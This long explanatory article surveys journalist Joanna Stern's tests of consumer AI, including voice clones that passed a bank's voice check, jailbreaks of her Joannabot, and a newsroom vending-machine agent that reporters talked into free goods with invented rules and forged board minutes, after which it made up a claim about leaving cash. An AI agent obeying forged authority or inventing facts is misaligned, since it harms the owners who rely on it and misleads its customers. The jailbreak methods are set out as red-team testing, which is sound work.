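# Joanna Stern on the everyday risks of AI: errors, privacy, impersonation and hype

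## Who Joanna Stern is and which AI risks she covers

Joanna Stern is an American technology journalist who writes and makes videos about consumer devices and software. She was a personal technology columnist at The Wall Street Journal for 12 years, until February 2026. She now runs New Things, a small media company, and is chief tech analyst at NBC News. Since 2023 much of her work has covered the artificial intelligence that ordinary people encounter, including chatbots, wearable recorders, cloned voices and household robots. Her book on the subject, *I Am Not a Robot: My Year Using AI to Do (Almost) Everything*, came out in May 2026.

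Stern began as a gadget reviewer. According to Masters of Scale, she co-created This Is My Next, a site that grew into the technology publication The Verge. After The Verge, she became technology editor at ABC News. In 2013 Rebecca Blumenstein, then at The Wall Street Journal, hired her to succeed Walt Mossberg, the paper's longtime technology reviewer. Blumenstein, now president of editorial at NBC News, recalled the hire in a March 2026 memo to NBC News staff, which Roush (2026) printed in *Stern joining NBC as chief tech analyst*.

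Stern's first Journal column, on December 31, 2013, was about the Hapifork, a Bluetooth-connected fork. Hardly anyone read it, according to her farewell memo, published in *WSJ personal tech columnist Stern is departing* (Roush, 2026). More than 500 columns and 400 videos followed before the last one on February 6, 2026. In that time she won an Emmy for a documentary, *E-Ternal: A Tech Quest to Live Forever*, and two Gerald Loeb awards, which honor business journalism. The memo also thanks colleagues for the "legal docs" that kept her wilder ideas "possible and safe". Few gadget reviewers need such help, but much of Stern's work consists of what she calls stunts, in which she sets up a situation where a product might go wrong and films what happens.

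New Things started in April 2026 as a newsletter and video operation. Axios' *NBC News partners with Joanna Stern to elevate tech coverage* (2026) reports that Stern remains an independent contractor under her arrangement with NBC. She publishes New Things separately and adapts some of its reporting for the network's television and digital channels, so her work reaches both people who sign up for a technology newsletter and people who happen to have the *Today* show on. TidBITS's *Joanna Stern Launches Independent Media Outlet New Things* (2026) quotes a passage from the New Things site in which she wrote that the question "Who is tech for?" drives the work, and that the answer should be the reader, whether that reader buys technology, uses it, is curious about it or distrusts it.

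### What a personal technology column is for

A personal technology column is meant to help readers make decisions, such as which product to buy or whether a setting is safe to leave on. *Joanna Stern*, her author page at The Wall Street Journal, gave the column's purpose as "helping people make smarter tech decisions". Stern described it in much the same way after she left the paper, saying in an interview excerpted in *Tech journalism for people who like fun* (Roush, 2026) that she had always tried to be "the person who guides you through the world of technology."

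In October 2026 Microsoft announced a laptop powerful enough to run advanced AI models by itself, without sending the user's requests to a data center. Stern (2026), in *Microsoft CEO on rogue AI agents, super laptops and Clippy*, gave the starting price ($2,600), said the machine looks a lot like a MacBook Pro, and reported that she got models running on it only "after some tinkering". She wrote that a buyer might gain more privacy, AI that works offline, and potentially less reliance on energy-hungry data centers. She covers energy use, the subject of whole books elsewhere, only in that last item.

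This purpose determines which risks the column covers. A column like this takes up a risk when it involves a product readers might buy or install, or a call they might answer, and continues to cover it if readers can do something about it, such as checking an answer, refusing a permission or keeping their money. Harms spread thinly over millions of people are harder to fit in, as are harms to people who never use the product and harms from systems that nobody can buy yet. A columnist can still write about these, but usually needs to approach them through a product or the head of a company that makes one.

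Stern uses AI in her own work and does not write as an opponent of it. In Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026), she said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was doing about 80 percent of the tedious work of starting her business, such as collecting insurance quotes and finding people to contact. She also said that she had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether to leave the Journal, and that it told her to quit. She has practical reasons to want these products to work, and her complaints are mostly those of a customer. Her reliance on them could also make her more forgiving than someone who had never found them useful.

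### Four recurring risks

Most of these products run on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of examples, called training data. A chatbot's core software, the model, has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word fragment, and it writes a reply by repeating that prediction. Its maker trains it further so that the replies are useful and polite. Many chatbots can also search the web, but the basic procedure produces text that fits the learned patterns, and a sentence can fit them and still be false.

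Errors are the first risk in Stern's coverage. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. It tends to read as smoothly as a true statement, so someone who asked because they did not know the answer may have trouble spotting it.

The risks are greater with AI agents, which can take actions, such as placing orders or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Their mistakes can cost money before anyone has read them. Companies try to stop a system from doing what they forbid by using guardrails, which include training, instructions and filters. Users can sometimes persuade a system to ignore its guardrails, which is called jailbreaking. Stern's best-known example is a vending machine in the Journal's office that ran on Claude. She got it to order live fish and give away a games console.

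Guardrails are meant to control how an AI system behaves. A company can also restrict what an agent can reach, however it behaves. Microsoft is rebuilding Windows to do this, with separate identities, isolated workspaces and limited permissions for agents. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told Stern that he regards every agent as an "insider risk", the term security staff use for an employee who has a valid key card and might misuse it.

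Stern also covers the risks AI poses to personal data. AI products collect data from their users and often from other people in the room. Through 2025 Stern wore a bracelet that transcribed what she said all day and turned the transcripts into summaries and to-do lists. She found it useful but, speaking to Semafor, called it "a surveillance device, to be clear." Companies may also train their models on writing, photographs or videos by people who have never been their customers and don't know their work was used. Companies often do not disclose their training data, and Stern pressed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, on this in 2024.

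Impersonation can harm people who don't use AI themselves. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from recordings of that person. Once the clone exists, someone can type any sentence and hear it in that voice. Voice clones are one kind of deepfake, a term for AI-made video, images or sound in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The same technique can be a convenience when the person consents and a fraud when they don't. In 2023 Stern cloned her own voice and tried the copy on her family and her bank.

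Hype here means the gap between what a company says its product does and what the product does in use. Stern's favorite example is humanoid robots. She told Semafor that they were not living up to their publicity, and one of the hosts fondly recalled her video of a home robot that spent five minutes trying to close a dishwasher. Besides leading people to waste money, overselling makes the risks from errors and data collection worse, because people decide how far to trust a product partly by what its maker tells them. Someone who believes an assistant is reliable will check its answers less and may give it access to an email account or a credit card.

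When Semafor asked Stern for the scariest technology she had met in the past year, she named her "AI boyfriend", a ChatGPT persona she had set up for the book. This example fits poorly with the other risks she covers, since the persona had not malfunctioned and she knew exactly what it was. She was frightened by how easily the conversation went on for hours, and by what a relationship without friction might do to people younger than she is.

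### The debate on catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to extinction. Much of the debate is about whether developers can build systems more capable than people and still have those systems do what people want. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence signed by many experts, ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The subject reached a much wider public on September 9, 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the Center's newsletter, described a surge of attention in the following days, which grew as heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, as Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call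 for AI development to slow down*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added, according to Fortune (2026), that the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system in line with human intentions. Critics suspected that the companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favor the leading firms, a view that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarized before disagreeing with it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied with a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. In 2024, more than half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is a good answer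 to the charge about motives, but it doesn't show whether the researchers' estimates are accurate. The dispute was still going on in late November, when Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its first public sale of shares. A day before the sale, the Center had led a public statement on the company's risk-taking, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, said had since drawn more than 1,000 signatories.

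### Three kinds of evidence

Stern gathers her material by staging tests of single products, living with products for a long time, and interviewing the people who run the companies.

A staged test can show that a failure is possible. If a company says its system will not do something and the system does it on camera, that one instance disproves the claim. It does not show how often the failure would happen to a customer who was not looking for it. The tester picks the situation, usually because trouble seems likely there, and the maker may change the software a week later. A product that withstands an afternoon of Stern's testing might still fail against a more patient attacker.

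Someone who wears a recorder for months learns more than a short test can show about how often its summaries are wrong, and whether the mistakes matter or are merely funny, at least in her own life. Some effects, such as growing reliance on a device, hardly show up in a short test. But the evidence from long use comes from one person, and Stern is an unusual one. She is a professional reviewer who hired fact-checkers for the book, and she kept parts of her life out of the experiment. She told Semafor that she would be "divorced, homeless" if she had handed over everything. Her year cannot represent the experience of a lonely teenager, or of someone who has never heard of AI hallucinations.

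An interview shows what a company will say on the record. This is useful because customers, regulators and later interviewers can hold the company to its public statements, and a refusal to answer a simple question is informative too. An interview is poor evidence about the product itself, though. When Nadella told Stern that Microsoft's security software notices an agent doing something unauthorized and "sort of shuts it down", he committed Microsoft to that description, but it would take a test to find out whether the software behaves that way.

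## Tests of single products: a voice clone, a chatbot, a vending machine and a home robot

Stern published four of her best-known AI tests in The Wall Street Journal between April 2023 and December 2025. She copied her own voice and face, gave readers a chatbot that imitated her, hosted an AI-run shop in the newsroom and spent a day with a humanoid housekeeper. Something went wrong in each test. How much that counts against a product depends on who was trying to make it fail and whether the version tested was the one customers get.

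### A cloned voice and face

In April 2023 Stern tried to take a day off and let software do her job, an experiment she described in *I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family* (2023). She used products from two companies. Synthesia makes video avatars, on-screen likenesses that speak whatever the customer types. Stern recorded about 30 minutes of video and nearly two hours of audio in a studio, and her avatar was ready a few weeks later. It cost $1,000 a year plus a monthly subscription. ElevenLabs makes speech software. Her producer uploaded about 90 minutes of her voice from old videos, and the tool produced a clone in under two minutes. Cloning started at $5 a month.

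The video avatar was convincing for a sentence or so, but colleagues on a Google Meet call realized it was fake, apparently because its posture was too good and it made no jokes. Some TikTok viewers noticed too.

The ElevenLabs voice was far better, although the headline's claim that it fooled her family is slightly exaggerated. Her sister said the clone sounded just like her but noticed that it never paused for breath. When the clone phoned her father and asked for his Social Security number, he realized something was wrong because it sounded like a recording of her. A fraudster would probably invent an emergency, leaving the victim less time to notice such flaws.

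Stern's credit card company, Chase, used voice biometrics, software that checks whether a caller sounds like the customer. Stern prepared her voice clone with answers she knew Chase would want, then dialed customer service. The clone replied when the automated system asked for her name and address. The system accepted the voice as hers and put the call through to a representative. When a video intern then called and imitated her as best he could, the system asked him for further verification.

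The intern's call makes this a much better test because it makes it less likely that Chase's system was letting through anyone who knew the right name and address. The clone's voice probably made the difference. But two calls are too few to estimate an error rate, and the clone only got through to a person, without gaining access to any money. A Chase spokeswoman said that voice was one of several tools for identifying callers and that customers had to provide more information before completing a transaction. Stern did not show that a clone could pass those later checks.

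*AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, includes an explanation labelled "AI generated" that classes the stunt as an incident with actual harm instead of a hazard. "Hazard" would have been more accurate, because Stern was calling about her own account and nobody lost anything.

Stern worried most about how little ElevenLabs asked of her. She clicked a button to declare that she had the necessary rights or consents and would not use the clone for fraud, which anyone with recordings of someone else could also have done. Synthesia required the person in the recording to give consent aloud, which is much harder to fake with old clips. Mati Staniszewski, a co-founder of ElevenLabs, replied that the company allowed cloning only in paid accounts, so it could trace misuse to an account holder. He also said it was building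 a tool to let people check whether audio came from its software. Tracing helps investigators after a fraud but does little for someone who has to decide during a phone call whether to believe the voice.

Listening closely offers little protection either. Stern asked Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, how people could spot synthetic audio and video, and he answered "good luck". He added that it was impossible to turn everyone into an AI detective. Hanging up and calling the person back on a known number works however good the clone is. Stern found some hope in the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led effort to attach verifiable information about origin to photos, video and audio. Synthesia had joined it. Such labels would help more with online videos than with phone calls from strangers.

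Stern described the prices, the consent rules and Chase's phone system as she found them in April 2023, and any of them may have changed. She expected the clones to improve.

### Joannabot

In September 2024 Stern made an AI product that other people tried to break, a chatbot called Joannabot that answered questions about the new iPhone 16 in something like her voice. It ran on Google's Gemini model, but Stern's team had it answer only from about a decade of her iPhone coverage and from data on Apple's website. According to KCRW's *A tech columnist built a chatbot for iPhone reviews. It got weird*, most people used it as she had hoped, naming their old phone and asking how the new one was better. She thought the summaries were really good and said the chatbot made fewer mistakes than she had expected.

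Other readers got the chatbot to write code, talk about movies and act as a Nazi. Stern was not surprised, because people were trying to fool it, and said it stayed on the subject of the iPhone 99% of the time.

That figure gives some idea of how common the failures were, which most stunts don't. But it was an estimate from a radio interview, and it measures whether the bot stayed on topic, not whether its answers were right. A shopper could ignore a 1% failure rate, but the Journal would have more to worry about. If readers asked 10,000 questions, about 100 exchanges would go off topic under a Journal columnist's name, and someone might screenshot any of them.

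The newsroom had tried to prevent this. *From iPhone Reviews to JFK*, the Journal's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, which won the prize for AI innovation in a large newsroom, described "clear guardrails" for its public bots, built from system instructions and "conversation wrappers". System instructions are text that a developer gives the model along with the user's text. The model has learned to give the instructions more weight than the user's text, but it processes both as language, which leaves room for jailbreaking.

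Stern's choice of subject was a more dependable protection. She told KCRW that she would not want a chatbot anywhere near sensitive election coverage. If Joannabot got a phone's storage size wrong, the reader would find out before buying. She also placed the bot beside her own written test notes, because chatbots sound so confident that people tend to trust them. The Journal went further for taxes, where a wrong answer can be expensive, and had its tax chatbot, Lars, show which article or tax-agency document each answer came from.

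### The newsroom vending machine

Joannabot could only talk, but Stern also tested an AI agent that ran a vending machine. In mid-November 2025 Anthropic, which had been trying an earlier version in its own offices, asked the Journal to be the first outside organization to try a newer one. Stern agreed, and the machine went broke over three weeks, as she recounted in a column that To Vima republished.

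The machine was a cabinet with a touch screen and a fridge bolted to it. It had no sensors or locks, so Stern stocked it by hand and customers paid on the honor system. The agent, a customized version of Claude called Claudius, ordered goods, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the newsroom's chat app. Its instructions were to generate profits. Andon Labs, a startup that works with Anthropic, built and installed everything.

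Claudius first ran on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It followed the rules strictly when only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, falsely told it that it was violating a Journal rule and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius made everything free. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, and the Journal sent the PlayStation back.

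Claudius also made things up. It was software in a chat channel and could not leave cash anywhere, but it told one of Stern's colleagues that it had left some at the side of the machine. Stern found her searching there one morning.

After a week Anthropic switched to a second version, with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and was supposed to keep Claudius in line. For a while Claudius refused discounts and special requests. Then Long came back with a PDF that described the shop as a public-benefit corporation devoted to "fun, joy and excitement" among Journal staff, along with forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve things and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which resisted at first and then accepted it, and everything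 was free again.

Stern called the experiment a complete disaster. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tries to break the company's own systems, told her it was enormous progress because earlier models would have done far worse. He saw every failure as something to fix, and he expected a model like Claudius to make people a lot of money one day.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's own report on machines in San Francisco, New York and London, gives some evidence for his view. With better models, better tools and stricter procedures, Claudius became much better at ordinary business with honest customers, and weeks that lost money largely disappeared. The most useful change was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters.

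Seymour, the AI chief executive, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic suspected that the business had started to make money in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so having one supervise the other added less protection than a second reviewer normally would.

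Anthropic's employees had also found ways to trick the agents. One proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, and the agents were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Another convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the name he wanted for the chief executive. The company brought in the Journal because its own staff had started to lose interest in tricking the agents, and it wanted hostile testers in a place it did not control.

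Graham was comparing Claudius with earlier models, while Stern was asking whether anyone should put it in charge of a shop. Anthropic largely agreed with her on that, and wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide. Both models used in the newsroom date from 2025, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since, so Claudius's losses are a poor guide to how an agent would manage the same shop today.

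Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the collapse may have happened because Claudius's context window filled up, making it easier to lose track of goals and rules. A context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. This explanation fits Long's 140 messages well but Barry's trick less well, since he needed only one invented rule, although the channel may already have been crowded by then. In its own report, Anthropic put more weight on training. It suggested that Claudius made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice because developers train these models to be helpful. If that is right, a larger context window would not be enough. An agent also needs a way to check who is entitled to give it orders, which Claudius lacked when Long produced her minutes.

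### The Neo robot

On October 28, 2025, a few weeks before the vending machine arrived, the robotics company 1X Technologies began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for the home. Stern had already spent a day with it. According to the column excerpt in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025), Neo nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. A person was controlling it remotely, or teleoperating it, with a virtual-reality headset. Merritt (2025) confirmed in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that Neo did nothing in the test by itself. KnowTechie's *This fancy home robot needs humans to do all the actual work* quotes Stern comparing the experience to a day with a toddler.

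1X was charging $20,000 for Neo, or $499 a month for at least six months. It told buyers that they could give the robot a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home. The same page disclosed that a "1X Expert" could guide Neo through chores it didn't know. A shopper could easily have thought that the expert was for rare cases, but in Stern's test the expert did everything.

Her test is weaker evidence about what Neo's software could do, because the software did not run during the demonstration. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that Neo could manage very basic tasks alone, such as opening a door, while Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of Robotics Slop* described remote control as the only way it could operate for now. Some of the clumsiness may have come from the remote control itself, and onboard software might do better. Road to VR's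 *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* pointed out that an operator with a headset and two hand controllers cannot feel whether a surface is soft or fragile.

Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, told Stern that Neo would do most things in the home autonomously when it shipped in 2026, although the quality would vary at first. The robot needed recordings of real homes to improve. Børnich said that anyone who bought a Neo in 2026 was accepting a "social contract", and that "if we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." He compared 1X to a big sister, who helps, rather than Big Brother, who only watches. He also said that customers could choose how much to share in return for a more useful robot.

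Børnich's argument about data is reasonable as engineering, since a robot that has to work in cluttered kitchens probably does need examples from them. The bargain is less attractive for the customer, who pays $20,000 and also supplies the data the company needs to finish the product. Early buyers give up the most privacy, and they do so before the robot can do much for them. Sharing less doesn't improve the trade much, since by his own account it makes the robot less useful.

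1X promised several safeguards. Operators would be company employees in the United States, according to Gizmodo. Owners could keep Neo out of parts of the home, and the robot might be able to blur the people it saw. BGR added that an operator would connect only for sessions the owner had scheduled in an app, that the owner could end a session at any time, and that the robot's ears would glow blue while someone was watching. A single day with the robot could not show how well these safeguards work.

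John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, read Stern's column and called Neo "nothing but a scam". He doubted that 1X would ever reach a practical degree of autonomy. His judgment goes well beyond what Stern found. Her test showed that Neo depended on a person in October 2025, and Børnich's promise was about 2026.

1X said in *NEO Factory*, published on April 30, 2026, that it had booked 10,000 Neo robots, a year's production, within five days of launch. It said its California factory had begun full-scale production, but the first robots were going to its own employees for testing at home. Some customers would get theirs in 2026, it said, and others later. In a press release, 1X claimed that new software let Neo generate and carry out its own actions in countless situations. OODA Loop's *1X Neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that the company still had not specified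 which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

In July, 1X released videos of the robot's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, cited reporting by WIRED that engineers had pre-programmed some of the movements or controlled them remotely. Stern had asked in her column nine months earlier who was really doing the work, and her question still applied to the company's own videos. TIME put the robot on its list of the year's best inventions on October 15 (*1X Neo*, 2026). On November 3, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called it "upcoming". He described a 1X video in which a defective Neo head, without a body, sat on some books and put on *The Lord of the Rings* when someone asked it to pick a movie. Employees were already using such heads to run their homes, which is a real use, though a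 smart speaker costs much less than the $20,000 robot.

### Failures under unusual conditions

Companies often respond to an embarrassing test by saying that ordinary customers would have had a different experience, and sometimes they are right. During the cloning test, Stern got both Synthesia and ElevenLabs to produce death threats in her voice. A Synthesia spokesman said that her account was for news organizations, which could use words the company might otherwise filter, and that moderators had later flagged and deleted the phrases. When Synthesia switched her to a standard account, Stern could no longer generate them, so ordinary customers can learn very little from her first result. ElevenLabs did not offer the same defense. Staniszewski instead described steps the company could take after a threat had been made: identifying anything made with its software, banning the account, and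 helping the authorities if someone broke the law.

The vending machine is a harder case. Graham told Stern that the model behind Claudius had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude, and Anthropic confirmed that it had added no new defenses against jailbreaks. Public Claude might well have refused to discuss buying stun guns, but it is less clear that the missing guardrails would have stopped Long. Many filters look for dangerous or forbidden content, and a set of board minutes has none. The trick worked because the agents accepted a forged document as authority. Anthropic attributes that kind of mistake to training models to be helpful, which applies to its public models too. The journalists were far more determined than most customers, but one person with a forged PDF is enough to set every price to zero, and a shop open to the public has to cope with such customers.

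Two of the tests also depended on the company's cooperation. Anthropic proposed the vending machine and chose the models, and 1X had to supply both a Neo and someone to operate it. A company can use such an arrangement to show its product at its best. If the product still fails, the company can hardly complain that the reviewer had a bad unit or used it wrongly. 1X had every reason to let Neo do at least one chore by itself in front of Stern's cameras, but it used an operator for all of them.

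## A year of living with AI: recording devices, health advice, companions and the verdict on hype

The vending machine and the Neo robot came near the end of a year-long experiment that Stern began on January 1, 2025, and recounts in her book *I Am Not a Robot*. In a review of the same title, Morris quotes her vow to "cram artificial intelligence into as many corners of my life as possible". Technology executives kept telling Stern that AI would change everything from medicine to relationships, and she wanted to see whether it would change her life.

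### One subject, 365 days

Stern's plan was to ask AI first whenever she ran into a problem. Besides chatbots, she included self-driving cars, a robot lawnmower and the software that hospitals use to read scans. The physician Eric Topol, who interviewed her about the book, put the number of products above 100. He listed her three rules for judging them: test ruthlessly, compare the product with a human doing the same job, and count the costs. Reviewers skip the second rule most often. Her robot lawnmower avoided the dog and found its way around the garden, but it only trimmed the grass lightly, and she still pays people to cut it.

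Stern did not let AI do everything, as the "almost" in the book's subtitle indicates. She told McKinsey's *Author Talks* that she turned down the tattoo and every haircut that AI suggested. In a 2026 radio interview, WOSU's *Author details fully incorporating AI into her life for one year*, she said that she had often refused to give AI her credit card. Her year is therefore most useful as evidence of which products an experienced and rather suspicious customer would keep.

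### Recording everyone in the room

Stern spent three months testing three wearable recorders, Bee, Limitless and Plaud. She wore the Bee, a transcribing bracelet, for much of the year. Its to-do lists reminded her of promises she had forgotten, and when she asked it to look back over her year, it produced a rather poetic piece about her children and her life with AI. She told McKinsey that it was like having a journal that could talk back.

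In The Verge's *Joanna Stern is not a robot, but she lived with them* (2026), an interview with her friend and former colleague Nilay Patel, Stern estimated that these devices capture 90 to 95 percent of what the wearer says. That is impressive for a microphone on a wrist, but it means that one word in every 10 to 20 is missing or wrong. A missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and nobody can check Bee's transcripts against the audio because Bee deletes it after transcription.

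The summaries can add their own mistakes. Al-Sibai reports in *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You* that Victoria Song, a reviewer at The Verge, wore a Bee for a month and found that it sometimes wrote "fanfiction" about her life. Her experience is compatible with Stern's, because the software can draw a false conclusion from a nearly perfect transcript, for example by mistaking a joke for a plan.

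Stern's bigger problem with the bracelet was that it recorded other people. She told a visiting plumber about it, and he was intrigued, but over time she began to forget to tell people. Its microphones could also pick up talk from another room. She stopped wearing it for those reasons, although she has since worn it again for a day at an event and found it valuable.

American law does little to protect a plumber from being recorded. *accessibility is not an excuse to forgo privacy* (2023), an essay about an earlier version of the Limitless pendant, noted that federal law and the laws of 35 states require only one party to consent to a recording. In those states the wearer can usually give that consent herself for any conversation she takes part in. But a bracelet left on a kitchen counter may record a conversation she has no part in, and her consent may not be enough for that. The essay's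 writer, who has a disability that makes typing painful, thought the pendant could be life-changing but still had serious doubts about it. For some people, a ban would mean losing much more than help remembering a to-do list.

The companies holding the transcripts can also be sold. Scientific American reported that Amazon bought Bee in 2025 and that Meta bought Limitless that December. Stern had given months of her family's conversations to a startup that later became part of one of the largest companies in the world. Unlike Stern, the plumber had no chance to read any terms.

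By May 2026 she had turned this into a general point. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Year With AI* (2026), an account of her talk there, she said that for AI to be most useful, people often have to adapt to it and essentially become a data set. An assistant cannot, for example, remind anyone of a promise it has no record of. She advises readers to decide how much they want to trade, telling them in *AI took over my life for a year. Here's what happened*, "You have control over what you do and don't use."

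Her own year suggests they have less control than that. She told The Verge that her radiologist had been using AI for a year before she found out. She still expects some kind of AI wearable to succeed, and she often wears Meta's camera glasses. They bother her less than the bracelet because she has to decide to put them on. That choice protects her but does very little for the people she looks at.

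### Health advice from specialist tools and from chatbots

Stern's mother had breast cancer three times, and Stern has dense breast tissue, in which tumors are hard to see. During the year she had a mammogram and an ultrasound at Mount Sinai in New York and sat with the radiologist who read them. The hospital's software was designed only to mark suspicious places on breast images for a doctor to examine.

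Stern told WOSU that the software marked three places on her ultrasound. The radiologist compared them with earlier scans and dismissed two, because they had been there before and had not grown. The third was new, and the radiologist decided to watch it. In StationLM's *Does Anyone Want AI Wearables?* (2026), a podcast transcript published the same day, Stern said that the radiologist was not worried about any of the three but wanted another look. In both accounts, the radiologist partly overruled the software but also changed her plans because of it. Stern said that everything turned out well.

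Three marks on one patient's scan can't show how often the software misses a tumor or raises a false alarm. The radiologist's statement to Stern that it had found cancers she had missed is more important, but it is also one doctor's recollection. Stern's visit is better evidence of how the work is divided between the software and the radiologist. The software marked a place the radiologist thought she might otherwise have passed over, and the radiologist had the old scans and decades of practice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of this kind of AI, once predicted that radiologists would soon be unnecessary, but Stern expects them to stay in charge.

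Similar software worked out less well at the dentist. It drew boxes around tartar and bone loss on her X-rays, and the dentist pointed to them while recommending an expensive four-part deep cleaning. Stern, who had never had trouble with her teeth, looked into it and concluded that such tools help some practices sell treatment that patients may not need. She told the podcast that some practices also press their dentists to explain why they drilled fewer cavities than the AI found. The boxes may have been accurate, but a small flaw on a tooth can justify drilling or just better brushing, and the practice earns more from drilling.

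Chatbots are different because they will discuss any symptom and no doctor has to see the answer. Whenever Stern was ill, she asked ChatGPT, and often Google's NotebookLM, what was wrong, and kept a tally of how the answers compared with the official diagnosis. She called the results "hit or miss, but honestly pretty good". The AI got her rash wrong, but she told McKinsey that it was right about her son's. Most of these were common complaints, such as a sinus infection, where a plausible guess will often be correct, so the results are weak evidence that a chatbot can be trusted with something rare. Stern also removes her personal details from test results, uploads them and has a chatbot explain them before her doctor calls. That seems safer, since a doctor will go over the same results.

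Stern tried an AI therapist and would still recommend a human one. She also visited researchers at Dartmouth who are building chatbots for particular kinds of therapy, and she expects such tools to do real good. She is more worried about people who simply open ChatGPT and use it for therapy.

Outside medicine, she replaced search engines with AI for everything except maps and business contact details. Tech Brew's *emotion ai is coming for your zoom calls* includes an excerpt from the book that presents this as a mock research paper with one subject. When her garage door stuck, she pointed her phone's camera at it and ChatGPT confidently blamed a faulty sensor. A repairman found that the real cause was a broken spring. She wrote that she never did anything "truly unhinged" because of a hallucination, but she often checked the answers. Even with the checking, she found AI faster than a page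 of links, and she kept using it after the year ended. She also noticed that she was visiting original sources less, which bothered her because she writes them.

### Companions, thinking and children

Before 2025, the risks in Stern's columns mostly involved products that failed or people who misused them. In 2025, she also wrote about risks that grow when a product works well.

Stern created an AI boyfriend using a prompt from Reddit that let ChatGPT choose its own name and gender. It chose Evan, which happened to be the name of her first boyfriend. She strapped a phone on a tripod into the passenger seat and drove about five hours from New Jersey to Dartmouth, in New Hampshire, with Evan as her only company. Over 48 hours, the conversation was almost all about her. When she asked about Evan's life, the software made one up, including a house on a lake.

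After the trip she closed the account so she wouldn't be tempted to keep talking. She is happily married, has two children and was there to write a chapter, so if she felt a pull, a lonely person might well feel a stronger one. But almost anyone left alone with a talking phone for two days would talk to it, and the trip isn't evidence of how many users become attached in ordinary life. Stern also interviewed a married mother near Chicago who had formed a relationship with a chatbot without being assigned to.

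Companies have different reasons to encourage or discourage intimacy with chatbots. Stern told The Verge that ChatGPT kept to the kind of romance found in a Nicholas Sparks novel. Replika, an app built for companionship, was far more sexual and let users pay to unlock more, which gives the company less reason to make the app less absorbing. By May 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, the flattering model behind Evan.

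Stern also worries about people losing the habit of thinking. She returned to Union College, where she had studied, and found a class that had let ChatGPT summarize the reading. One student, Grace, told her, "I'm not doing the thinking", and said she had started making herself do it again. Stern handed in a research proposal written by AI and got a B+, according to a review quoted by Book Marks, a site that collects reviews. The shortcut worked in that course, but the grade doesn't measure its effect on a student over four years. Grace's account is better evidence of that effect, though she is only one student.

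Stern wrote the book herself, partly because the AI's prose was terrible and partly because she thinks by writing. She used AI for research, transcription and endnotes. At the end of the year she said, probably half joking, that she was no longer sure she could write an email entirely on her own.

Stern worried most about children. When her older son's praying mantis turned brown, ChatGPT, using the phone's camera, said it was pregnant. The boy called his grandfather to tell him, and a few days later the mantis died. Stern thinks the mistake did her son good because he learned to question answers. For Hanukkah she gave her younger son a stuffed toy with a chatbot inside. It kept getting things wrong, he found its voice annoying, and he kicked it around. She told Masters of Scale that she was happy he hated it, because she could imagine him alone, talking to it for hours, if he had liked it.

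### What she wants done

Stern says no child should have a companion chatbot before 16, "or maybe ever", and no child of any age should have an AI stuffed animal. According to Sullivan (2026), in *What Joanna Stern Learned After a Year of Letting AI Run Her Life*, Stern thinks parents should absolutely restrict children's access to AI. Stern's own advice is a little more permissive, as she wants children to learn to use these tools with a parent nearby who says aloud when an answer is wrong.

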